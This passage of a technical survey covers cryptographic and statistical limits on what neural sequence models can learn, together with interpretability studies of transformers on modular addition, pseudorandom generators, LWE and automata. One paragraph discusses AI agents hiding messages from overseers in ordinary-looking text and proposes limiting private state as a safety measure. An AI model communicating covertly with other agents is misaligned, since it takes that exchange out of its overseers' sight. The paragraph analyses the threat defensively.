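One of their examples is a request to decrypt a given ciphertext. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely messages, so each ciphertext has one correct decryption and 1,023 wrong ones. If the encryption is secure, no efficient classifier can tell correct decryptions from wrong ones much better than by guessing, so the misclassification rate is close to one half. The model's error rate when it generates a decryption is then at least about 0.999 − δ. A model with no information about the message would do about as badly, since it would guess correctly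 about once in 1,024 attempts.

A model that always answers "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would have high log loss on training text that consists of correct decryptions.

Kalai and colleagues use the same inequality for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. These errors occur because the text doesn't contain enough information about the missing birthdays. With encryption, the examples can contain enough information to determine the key, but no efficient algorithm can find it.

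### When no setting of the weights is good enough

In all the results so far, the learner lacks a secret. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that remain hard even when nothing is secret and the designer can choose the weights freely. The paper models a trained predictor as a sequence of efficient circuits, each reading all the previous tokens and producing the next one.

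Let f be a public one-way function and X a random string of n bits. Suppose the text consists of f(X) followed by X. A good predictor has to produce a matching X after reading f(X), which means inverting f. A number followed by its prime factors is a familiar example. If X comes first, the predictor only has to compute f(X) from X, which is easy.

The proof gives a bound on log loss. Let p be the probability that an efficient predictor, prompted with f(X), continues with a string that f maps to f(X). Real text always contains such a string, but the predictor assigns this only probability p, so its expected loss is at least log₂(1/p) bits above a perfect predictor's. If no efficient algorithm inverts f with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, every efficient predictor has an excess loss of at least 80 bits per text. So no network of feasible size can express the function from prefixes to correct probabilities.

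An efficient language model can't match the output distribution of a pseudorandom generator, though an ordinary program can by storing a random seed. The model retains nothing between tokens that it couldn't recompute from the visible text, so it can't keep a seed hidden from the reader. Given only the earlier output, no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. The best the model can do is choose each bit uniformly at random, but n such bits follow a different distribution from n bits generated from a shorter seed.

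A small amount of hidden memory doesn't change this. Arnon and colleagues prove that a model without memory can imitate one with k bits of memory if its circuits are roughly 2ᵏ times larger, which is about a thousand times larger for ten bits. If k grows only logarithmically with n, this factor is only polynomial in n, so the memory isn't enough to overcome the obstacle. A model can overcome it with enough private memory to hold the seed, or with access to an external program.

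The same theorem limits secret communication between AI agents. Suppose two agents share no secret and use only public keys to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. If they generate text token by token with little private state, they can't accurately reproduce the distributions this requires. Arnon and colleagues suggest limiting private state as a safety measure.

These results also depend on the order of generation. A model that can insert tokens anywhere could write X first and then place f(X) in front of it. The limits on generating f(X) followed by X therefore apply to left-to-right prediction, not to generative models in general.

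### Generating new members of a language

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study a generator that sees valid strings of an unknown language one at a time. After each one, it must output a valid string it hasn't seen yet, and nobody tells it whether the output was correct.

Each language has a secret seed of λ bits. For every index i, the only valid string consists of i and a λ-bit value that a function H computes from the seed and i. H is a random oracle, an idealised random function that everyone can query but nobody can compute any other way.

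A generator with unlimited computing power never makes a mistake. It finds all the seeds that fit the examples, then searches for a new index at which they all give the same value. Suppose λ = 2 and the first example leaves only the seeds 00 and 01. If both give the value 01 at index 2, that value is valid whichever seed is correct. Because there are infinitely many indices, such an index exists with probability 1, but finding one can take an extremely long time.

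Li and colleagues prove that if a generator makes only polynomially many queries per output, then for large enough λ, some seed causes it to make exponentially many mistakes on average. With T queries, it produces the correct value at a new index with probability at most (T + 2)/2^λ. For λ = 128 and 2⁶⁰ queries, this bound is about 2⁻⁶⁸.

This theorem requires no unproved assumption, but it is about an idealised function. Li and colleagues leave open whether an actual efficient function could replace the oracle, and whether more natural classes of languages are hard in the same way.

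### How firm are the assumptions in December 2026?

AI systems have recently found weaknesses in cryptography, so the assumptions behind these bounds need another look. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported improved attacks on a candidate signature scheme and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and none of the learning bounds above depends on either scheme.

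A more serious report followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices. Without the algorithms' names, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses break an assumption behind any of the learning bounds.

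The four lattice papers, released on 30 November, are relevant to LWE. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and solving LWE means finding a lattice point close to a given point. In plain LWE, each sample has its own random list of numbers. Practical systems usually save space with structured versions called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which one random list generates many samples. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of the papers describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, while the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

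The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. But the attack has an advantage only on very large instances. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the standardised systems are far smaller, using algebraic structures of degree 256, 512 or 1,024. A panel of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest of these systems.

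Chen and colleagues' bound uses independent random inputs, so it depends on unstructured lattice problems being hard. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for them. Anthropic also found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured, that runs on ordinary computers. Language models train on ordinary computers, so a bound on their learning only has to assume that the problem is hard for those machines. For the same reason, the quantum factoring algorithm known since the 1990s doesn't weaken Kearns and Valiant's theorem for these learners.

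In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logical satisfiability problem requires exponential time on ordinary computers. Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that lower bounds conditional on this hypothesis lose their basis. He also calculates that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. CIRG mentions that the refutation has led to attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. Most of the learning bounds above assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so an algorithm slightly faster than exponential doesn't contradict them.

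The table shows what each bound assumes and how the published findings affect it. It leaves out the unnamed weaknesses.

| Hard task | Assumption | Effect of the published 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Learning small circuits | Some one-way function exists | None |
| Learning finite automata, with or without next-symbol labels | RSA or factoring is hard | None |
| Predicting the output of small random machines | LPN is hard | None |
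| Learning networks with two hidden layers | Learning with rounding is hard, which unstructured LWE supports | Stronger support |
| Learning shallow networks, or automata on random inputs | Local generators are secure | None |
| Generating f(X) followed by X, as in Arnon and colleagues | f is one-way | Depends on the choice of f |
| Generating new strings, as in Li and colleagues | None, but H is an idealised function | None |

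The bound for small circuits is the firmest of the conditional bounds because it holds if any one-way function exists. Bounds for simpler classes depend on particular problems being hard, but some classes have several proofs that rely on different problems. If factoring were easy on ordinary computers, Kearns and Valiant's proof would no longer show that automata are hard to learn, but Daniely and Vardi's proof still would if local generators are secure. The padding argument of Bhattamishra and colleagues works for any distribution of inputs, so it would extend that hardness to next-symbol labels.

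A fast factoring algorithm also wouldn't provide a way to learn automata. Kearns and Valiant's theorem turns a learner into a factoring algorithm, and nobody has shown how to turn a factoring algorithm into a learner.

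## What does success on a hard sequence reveal about the algorithm inside?

Transformers have learned several tasks that resemble the hard problems behind these bounds, such as predicting pseudorandom number generators and finding LWE secrets. None of these results contradicts a theorem, because in each case at least one of the theorem's conditions didn't hold. Finding out which one narrows down what the model could be computing. (For a cryptographic bound, the hardness assumption could also be false, but none of the results below needs that explanation.)

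### Which condition failed?

Sometimes the problem is too small for the bound to matter. By the earlier estimate, gradient descent can find 3 secret positions among 50 from about 20,000 examples, so success at that size is unsurprising.

For larger problems, the main explanations lead to different expectations about the inside of the model:

| What went differently | What to expect inside | How to test it |
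|---|---|---|
| The target wasn't a typical member of the class | Structure that fits this target only, such as large weights on a few positions | Train new models on randomly drawn targets of the same size |
| The training data showed intermediate steps | Internal values that match some of those steps | Retrain without the steps, or alter one internal value and see whether the answer changes to match |
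| The inputs weren't uniformly random | A simpler rule that works only on common inputs | Test the model on uniformly random inputs |
| Memory or partial correlation was enough for the score | A lookup table, or a rule for the easy part of the output | Use new inputs and score each part of the output separately |
| The model worked from individual examples in its prompt | A general procedure, with no secret stored in the weights | Replace the examples with ones from a different secret, without retraining |

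More than one of these can apply. Training might also have exploited individual examples, in which case the weights would hold the secret after all. If training used large batches of fresh examples with added noise, the statistical-query bounds would apply again, so learning should fail.

Suppose a model correctly computes the parity of 20 secret positions among 100. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible subsets of 20 positions, far too many for gradient descent to search. If written steps in the training text revealed the subset, the weights store that one subset, and putting labelled examples of another parity in the prompt won't change the model's answers. If the model instead performs Gaussian elimination on the examples in its prompt, its answers will change to match the new parity.

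Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from a model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Ablation removes a component, and patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. If the model's prediction then changes in the expected way, the component contributes to that prediction.

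### Addition on a circle

One of the most thoroughly analysed networks adds two numbers modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had width 128, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly. After about 10,000 passes over the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, which can't be explained by memorising the training answers.

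The network places each number a on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/113 for some whole number k. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, and because 113 corresponds to a whole number of turns, this automatically gives the sum modulo 113. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 only for the correct answer.

With a single frequency k, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a small error could change the result. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

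Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a model gets by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The bounds for hidden functions don't cover this task, because the target is fixed and public. But even though researchers can check every possible input, they can learn little about the algorithm from accuracy alone. High accuracy on new pairs ruled out pure memorisation, but researchers had to inspect the network to find that it was using rotations.

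Other networks solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which one-layer feedforward networks used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 here, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings also led to different circuits. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds a small set of frequencies in recurrent networks too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that such features emerge from random starting weights through a "lottery ticket" mechanism. Periodic components therefore seem common, but their number and how the network combines them depend on the architecture and training.

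### Pseudorandom number generators

A linear congruential generator produces each number from the previous one by the rule x → (ax + c) mod m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on values of a and c absent from the training data. The weights therefore can't contain the answer, and the model has to work from the numbers in its context.

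It can do this without first working out a and c. Take a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, starting from 0:

0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1, and then 0 again

The numbers alternate between even and odd, so the lowest bit repeats every two steps. The remainders modulo 4 cycle through 0, 3, 2, 1, so the lowest two bits repeat every four steps. A predictor can copy those two bits by looking back four steps. With m = 2,048, it can copy the lowest seven of the eleven bits by looking back 128 steps.

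For m = 2,048, one layer with one attention head was enough. Its embedding, the table that turns each number into a vector, groups numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 4 and higher powers of 2. The head attends mainly to the number 2ᵏ steps back, for the largest k the context allows, and accuracy jumps each time the context length reaches another power of 2. When Tao and colleagues masked every position except the one with the most attention, the model could still copy the low bits but not predict the high ones. The positions that receive less attention must therefore supply information about the high bits.

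If the modulus is also new, the model needs at least three layers. Some first-layer heads specialise in remainders for particular prime factors. For m = 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², removing the head for 7 left the model unable to predict the base-7 digits, but it still predicted the base-2 and base-3 digits better than chance. Another head estimates the modulus by attending to the largest numbers so far. When Tao and colleagues ran the model on a sequence with modulus 2,048 and replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1,024, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024. The researchers don't know in detail how later layers compute the higher digits.

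Two-layer models of width 1,024 reached 100% accuracy for fixed moduli up to 2³². The context length they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus. With equally long contexts, they did worse on multipliers that specialists recommend for their statistical quality than on arbitrary ones.

Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they scramble each number with shifts and rotations and output only part of it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained four-layer models with up to 52 million weights on these generators, using moduli m up to 2²². The models exceeded 90% accuracy on generators with new parameters after seeing about ½√m outputs, or 1,024 for m = 2²². On a simpler generator with m = 2¹⁶ that outputs only the top bit of each number, accuracy reached 95% by the 256th output.

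Training often stalled on large moduli. At m = 2²⁰, a model trained from random weights reached only 4% accuracy at the 640th output after 75,000 steps. Starting from a model trained on m = 2¹⁸ avoided the long plateau and gave much higher accuracy. The embeddings help explain why. They group numbers by how many zeros their binary form contains and how many separate runs those zeros make, and rotating the bits in a circle changes neither. The same grouping appears at larger moduli, so a model can reuse it. But Tao and Barkeshli say the mechanism is not yet fully explained, and the clusters alone don't show how the model predicts the next output.

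These results don't contradict the cryptographic bounds. Neither type of generator is designed to be cryptographically secure, and both have regularities that a model can learn piece by piece. Each additional bit that the model predicts reduces the loss, unlike a partial solution to a hidden parity. The number of outputs needed also rises steeply. The default generator in the NumPy software library has a 128-bit state, so if the ½√m rule continued to hold, predicting it would take about 2⁶³ outputs. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack that needs only 64 outputs, although it assumes that the attacker knows the multiplier.

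### Sparse secrets in learning with errors

LWE is a harder test because cryptographers do rely on it. *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers to predict the noisy inner product of a known list of numbers with one fixed secret. The secrets were sparse, with a few ones and the rest zeros. The main model had two encoder layers of width 1,024 and two decoder layers of width 512, and applied some of these layers repeatedly.

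They then used the trained model to find the secret by giving it inputs with one large number and zeros everywhere else. The correct output for such an input is large when the secret has a 1 at that position and small when it has a 0. This method often worked soon after the loss began to fall, long before the model's predictions were accurate. A model can therefore depend on a secret in a detectable way even while it predicts poorly.

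With a modulus of 251, the attack recovered secrets with three ones among up to 128 positions. Even at 128 positions, there are only 341,376 such secrets, and training used about five million samples, so an ordinary program could check every candidate with much less computation. The samples also came from Ring-LWE, whose extra structure may have helped the attack.

Dense secrets were much harder. In noiseless tests with arbitrary whole numbers in the secret, the models exceeded 90% accuracy on lists of two numbers for moduli up to 967. They failed on every longer list that Wenger and colleagues tried.

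The modulo operation may be what makes dense secrets difficult. If all the secret's entries are 0 or 1, the inner product is a sum of a few entries of the known list. When the sum stays below the modulus, nothing wraps around, and the task is ordinary linear regression. Wenger and colleagues tested this by limiting the size of the numbers in the list. For secrets with 50 entries, they could then recover those with up to 15 ones, compared with 4 without the limit. *SALSA VERDE* (2023) also explains success at smaller moduli by the share of training samples without wrap-around.

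Before training, the later attacks combine samples using lattice reduction, which makes many of the numbers smaller, so the lists are no longer uniformly random. *TAPAS* reports baselines for lists of 512 numbers, in which a four-layer transformer recovered secrets with up to 63 ones when preprocessing had reduced the typical size of the numbers to 40% of the original, but only up to 6 ones when it had reduced it to 90%. The modulus also differed between these datasets, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result agrees with the experiment that limited the numbers directly. The baselines also used favourable secrets, with only three or four ones at the positions that preprocessing hadn't reduced.

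A simpler attack did about as well on the same two datasets, recovering up to 60 ones on the first and 6 on the second. It guesses the secret at the unreduced positions and finds the rest by linear regression. So the transformer may not have needed to learn general modular arithmetic, although similar results don't prove that it uses the same method. *NoMod* (2025) describes a variant called SALSA PICANTE that reads parts of the secret from the transformer's attention. This is evidence of where the secret affects the model, but not of how the model calculates its predictions.

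### Shortcuts to automata

Tracking a finite automaton seems to require one update per symbol, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. Each model read 100 symbols and had to output the automaton's state after each one, in a single pass and without seeing its earlier outputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences.

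With only 16 layers, these models can't process 100 symbols by making one update per layer. Liu and colleagues prove that shorter methods exist. Every symbol acts as a function from states to states, and such functions can be combined in any grouping. One layer can combine neighbouring pairs, the next can combine those results into groups of four, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols.

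Some automata allow even shallower methods. To compute the parity of all the symbols so far, a model can count the ones with one attention layer and then use the feedforward part to convert the count to odd or even. But the feedforward part has to learn the answer for each count separately. If the symbols are fair coin flips, only about one in 500 sequences of 100 symbols has fewer than 35 or more than 65 ones, so the model rarely sees such counts at the final position.

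Liu and colleagues found the failures expected from this method. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones, was lower for counts that were rare in training, and dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy, as did transformers that wrote out each state and had attention biased towards recent tokens.

These failures support the counting explanation, but they are evidence from the model's behaviour, not from interventions inside it. Liu and colleagues also examined attention in a model that tracks a walker on a line with a wall at each end. They found that some heads picked out the most recent contact with a wall, as in one of their theoretical constructions. They could interpret only a few simple models and don't claim that the trained networks match the constructions in their proofs.

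The lower bounds for large parities don't apply here because the training data includes the state after every symbol, which provides intermediate supervision even though the model never reads those states as input. Liu and colleagues hid some of the states at random in a task about permutations of five objects. As they hid more, transformers increasingly failed to find good solutions, while a recurrent network still succeeded.

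### Two ways to track a permutation

Permutation tasks also show that models can reach the same answers by different methods. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give the current order after each one. Most experiments used the 160-million-weight version of Pythia, a family of open models, while others used GPT-2 models or other sizes of Pythia.

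Some models behave as if they combine rearrangements in groups of two, four, eight and so on, much like the shortcut above. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. Other models first compute the parity of the permutation, which is whether an even or odd number of swaps produces the current order. This rules out half of the orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects or 60 of 120 for five. These models then use a similar grouping method to find the correct order among those left.

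Parity is an easy shortcut in this setting, although it is the standard example of a function that is hard to learn by gradient descent. The model only has to count the odd rearrangements. It can start by learning to do this on very short sequences, because the training data gives the correct order after every step.

To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final order. They then restored one layer's original internal values for a stretch of tokens from the start of the sequence and checked whether the original answer returned. In associative models, the length of the stretch that affected whether the answer returned grew exponentially with depth, as expected from the grouping method. In models that use parity, restoring the values in the middle layers sometimes recovered the rest of the answer but not its parity.

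Other tests divided the models the same way. In the models that used parity, a linear probe could read parity from early layers, and some attention heads focused on the odd rearrangements. In the associative models, a probe could read parity only at the final layer or not at all. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model updated the order one step at a time. They caution that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses exactly that algorithm.

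Both types of model were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly, though associative models usually continued to work on somewhat longer sequences. Models that use parity still predicted it correctly at lengths where they got the full order wrong, whereas associative models started to get both wrong at the same length.

Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity method. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary language and the parity method if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also steer models toward either method by changing what they trained them on first. Starting with parity led to the parity method, even in pretrained Pythia models. Starting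 with documents in which certain permutations tended to occur together always led to the associative algorithm, although those documents contained no information about how permutations combine.

### How far accuracy narrows the candidates

Accuracy rules out some algorithms. A memorised table of the training examples can't explain success on new sequences when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples, nor can a single secret stored in the weights explain success on generators with new parameters. We can also rule out some sequential methods without inspecting the model, because it has a limited number of layers.

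But accuracy can't distinguish between algorithms that agree on every input in the test. A method that looks up parity from a count and one that updates it symbol by symbol give the same answers on every sequence whose count is in the table. More test sequences of the same kind may never separate them, because sequences with counts outside the table are extremely rare. Longer sequences and unusual counts are more informative, as are interventions, which can separate algorithms even where they give the same answers.

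Success on a problem that is hard in the worst case can also suggest the wrong mechanism. The experiments with smaller numbers suggest that the transformer recovered LWE secrets using something much closer to linear regression. Someone who knew only that it had succeeded might conclude that it had learned modular arithmetic in hundreds of dimensions. It's therefore worth running the simplest method that exploits the same data before drawing conclusions about the inside of a model.

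### Does gradual learning make circuits easier to understand?

The lower bounds also have a more hopeful interpretation. If gradient descent can find a complicated function only through a series of small improvements, then each part of a trained network should have begun with simple pieces that later ones built on. Researchers could trace this development and explain one small change at a time, which would be easier than explaining a large mechanism that had appeared all at once.

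Several of these networks learned in stages. In the network that adds modulo 113, the rotation method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes over the data, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. The models for linear congruential generators first learned to copy sequences that repeat within the context, and later learned to predict sequences with longer periods. Some permutation models learned parity over the full training length before they learned the complete order.

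However, the training history is sometimes hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues tracked the growth of the rotation method by measuring the five frequencies that the finished network uses, so they had to understand the final algorithm before they could recognise its earlier stages. The associative permutation models learned parity and the full order together, so there was no separate parity stage to observe. Training can also erase intermediate stages. The modulo-113 network lost its memorised answers once the rotation method worked, and the models that learned parity from written steps later gave the answer without writing the steps.

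A record of training can still be easier to examine than the finished network. Li and colleagues could classify their permutation models after 10,000 steps from the pattern of correct parities and orders at different lengths, before the full evidence from probes and patching had emerged. This worked because they already knew which two algorithms to look for, and nobody has such a list for most of what a large language model learns.

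## Does accurate prediction require a world model?

The two methods for tracking permutations give the same answers, and both keep track of the current order of the objects in some form. For perfect prediction, we can prove part of a more general claim, that a good predictor must have a world model whatever algorithm it uses. A world model here means internal state that tracks the process behind the data and that the model uses to make its predictions. Real predictors are imperfect, though, and a model can get very close to the lowest possible loss while missing a lot about the process.

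### What exact prediction requires

Suppose each token is a turn that a taxi makes in a city. Two routes that end at the same corner allow the same further turns, which is normally not true of routes that end at different corners. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, generalises this idea. Two histories belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations can follow both, and the smallest automaton for a language has one state for each group.

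An exact predictor must distinguish between histories in different groups. Suppose "left, left, right" is possible after history A but not after history B. A model that made the same predictions after both, at every step of this continuation, would be wrong about one of them. An exact predictor's predictions must therefore differ at some step, which requires information that distinguishes A from B. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model generates exactly the valid sequences of an automaton if and only if, after every valid history, it gives positive probability to exactly the valid next tokens.

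The chain rule extends the argument from valid and invalid tokens to probabilities. The usual example is a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random among hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state, but can calculate the probability of each state given the symbols so far. These probabilities form a belief state, which contains all the information in the past symbols that helps predict later ones.

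For example, suppose a machine has a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It tosses one of them, swaps coins with probability 10%, and repeats. If both coins are equally likely at first, a head raises the probability that the next toss uses the biased coin to 61%, and a tail lowers it to 23%. The probability that the next toss lands heads is 75% after a head and 59% after a tail. Different beliefs about the coin always give different predictions here, so an exact predictor has to distinguish them. The machine has only two hidden states, but the number of possible beliefs keeps growing as the history gets longer.

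This argument is about information, so it doesn't require a compact or orderly internal state. A table with the correct prediction for every possible history would satisfy it. So would a model that represented two routes to the same corner differently, as long as its predictions after both were the same. A transformer can also reread the whole history at every token, so it needn't compute a fact until the token where the fact matters. A recurrent network can't defer the computation this way, because its internal state is its only record of earlier tokens.

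### How much of the past is enough?

Nearly perfect prediction can require much less than a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet every move it can make is legal on more than 99% of possible boards.

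*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) bounds how much a predictor loses by using only recent tokens. Let I be the mutual information between past and future, which is the number of bits that everything seen so far reveals about everything still to come. The paper proves that the best predictor restricted to the last ℓ tokens has an average log loss at most I/ℓ bits above that of the best predictor that sees the entire past. A window of I/e tokens is therefore enough to keep the average excess to at most e bits.

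The proof adds up the short-window predictor's excess loss, which is how much worse it does than the full-history predictor, over any stretch of ℓ tokens. On average, each token carries at least as many bits of information about the distant past as the excess loss on that token. The ℓ tokens together carry at most I bits about what came before the stretch, so their excess losses sum to at most I and average at most I/ℓ.

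A hidden Markov model passes information from past to future only through its current hidden state. With 1,024 hidden states, I is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so a window of 100 tokens keeps the average excess below 0.1 bits. This holds however far back the dependencies reach. For example, if a machine endlessly repeats a fixed random string of 1,024 bits, its state always records its position in the string, but a predictor can almost always find that position from the last 20 bits, because the chance that those 20 bits also occur elsewhere in the string is only about 0.1%.

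In that example, the window works because recent tokens reveal the hidden state. In other cases, it works only because averaging obscures its failures. If a detail on the first page of a novel settles a single yes-or-no question 100,000 tokens later, a predictor that has lost the detail has about one extra bit of loss, which averages out to 0.00001 bits per token. Sharan and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt average error where long-range dependencies matter, and suggest scoring predictors only at selected positions.

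The bound is weak when the past contains a lot of information about the future. If the first half of a long text contained 10,000 bits of information about the second half, the bound would require a window of 100,000 tokens for an excess of 0.1 bits.

Learning what follows each window can also take an enormous amount of data. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible windows of 100 bits. A hidden machine with n states and an alphabet of d symbols has only on the order of n² + nd parameters, and a learner with unlimited computing power needs only about that many observations. But Sharan and colleagues prove that for some families of hidden Markov models, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d needs a number of observations equal to d raised to a power proportional to (log n)/e, which is similar to the number needed to learn the table of windows.

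For large alphabets, this result assumes that it is hard to refute certain random constraint problems, that is, to certify that no assignment of values comes close to satisfying a long list of random constraints. For small alphabets, Sharan and colleagues base a similar result on the assumed hardness of learning parity with noise. If these assumptions hold, an efficient learner with too little data for the table can't make up for the shortage by discovering the hidden machine.

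### What low loss guarantees about longer outputs

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that when a recurrent network's average loss per token is low enough, an observer has little advantage in distinguishing its longer continuations from real text. The observer is also a recurrent network, with limited size and running time. It receives a prefix of a real document and the next k tokens, and has to tell whether those tokens are the real continuation or the model's. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags generated continuations and how often it flags real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents.

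Suppose a recurrent network has the lowest possible loss for its size, and a somewhat larger network could not reduce that loss by ε²/4k or more. Then no such observer has an advantage above ε. If an observer had an advantage of α, we could improve the model by multiplying the probability of every continuation the observer flags by e^(−α) and rescaling. This would reduce the loss by at least α²/4k, and the improved model would be a recurrent network larger only by enough to contain the observer and some working memory. If α were above ε, this would contradict the assumption about larger networks. The proof does not require finding the observer or knowing what it checks.

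For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.0004 bits per token. The loss can fall by this much only a limited number of times as the network grows, so at most sizes the next step up brings a smaller improvement. Cao and Vempala pick a starting size at random from a large enough range and show that it passes the test on the first attempt with probability at least 90%. The required network size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the observer's size, and doesn't depend on document length.

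The theorem constrains sequences of tokens as well as single tokens. If a small network can check whether ten moves in a game are legal, then a model that satisfies the theorem must generate legal ten-move sequences almost as often as they occur in real games. After typical openings, the model needs whatever information about the board determines whether the next ten moves are legal.

The theorem doesn't determine how the model gets or stores that information, because any mechanism that produces the right outputs satisfies it, including a very slow one. The improved models in the proof go through all possible k-token continuations, so their running time can be exponential in k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts, such as numbers followed by their prime factors, which are easy to check but hard to find. Their observers also test the model only on prefixes from real documents,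 so the model may behave very differently after an unusual prefix. The guarantee applies to the network with the lowest loss among networks of its size, which gradient descent may not find.

### Properties that no local pattern reveals

A publicly known parity rule is enough to make trained networks predict worse than the best possible networks. In 49-bit strings with an even number of ones, any 48 bits look like independent coin flips. The same is true of strings with an odd number of ones, so no statistic of 48 or fewer bits can distinguish the two sets. If every training string has an even number of ones, the first 48 bits determine the last. A model that misses this rule has a log loss one bit higher per string, or about 0.02 bits per token.

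Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable phases of matter*, trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks on a related distribution from quantum error correction. Sampling starts with a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and, for each pair of neighbouring cells, flips both bits with probability p, so the number of ones is always even. When p was small, the ones mostly occurred in close pairs, and deeper networks came closer to learning that the total is even. When p was above about 0.11, the loss stayed at least one bit per grid above the minimum, and the networks generated even and odd grids equally often.

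Kumar and colleagues' hardness proof covers learners that only query averages of functions of a few bits at a time. They give several arguments that gradient descent from ordinary random starting weights behaves like such a learner, but for general networks this remains partly an assumption. The starting weights also matter. A recurrent network that started from the even-parity distribution learned the task easily.

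A recurrent network can track parity with a single bit of internal state, so the lowest-loss network of even modest size would get the last bit right. Cao and Vempala's theorem is about this lowest-loss network, which training didn't find. The researchers could tell that training had fallen short only because they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which nobody can do for natural text.

### Which structure can a bounded predictor use?

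The process that generated the data may also be the wrong thing to look for inside a model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define the structure in data relative to an observer with limited computing time in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider all programs that calculate probabilities within the time limit and choose the one with the smallest sum of program length, in bits, and expected log loss on the data. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of its learnable structure. The program's expected loss is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer.

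The best efficient predictor of a sequence may contain no model of the process that generated it. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output with a short program and the seed. For an efficient observer, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is nearly as large as the output is long, while the epiplexity is close to a small constant. The best efficient predictor therefore treats every bit as a coin flip.

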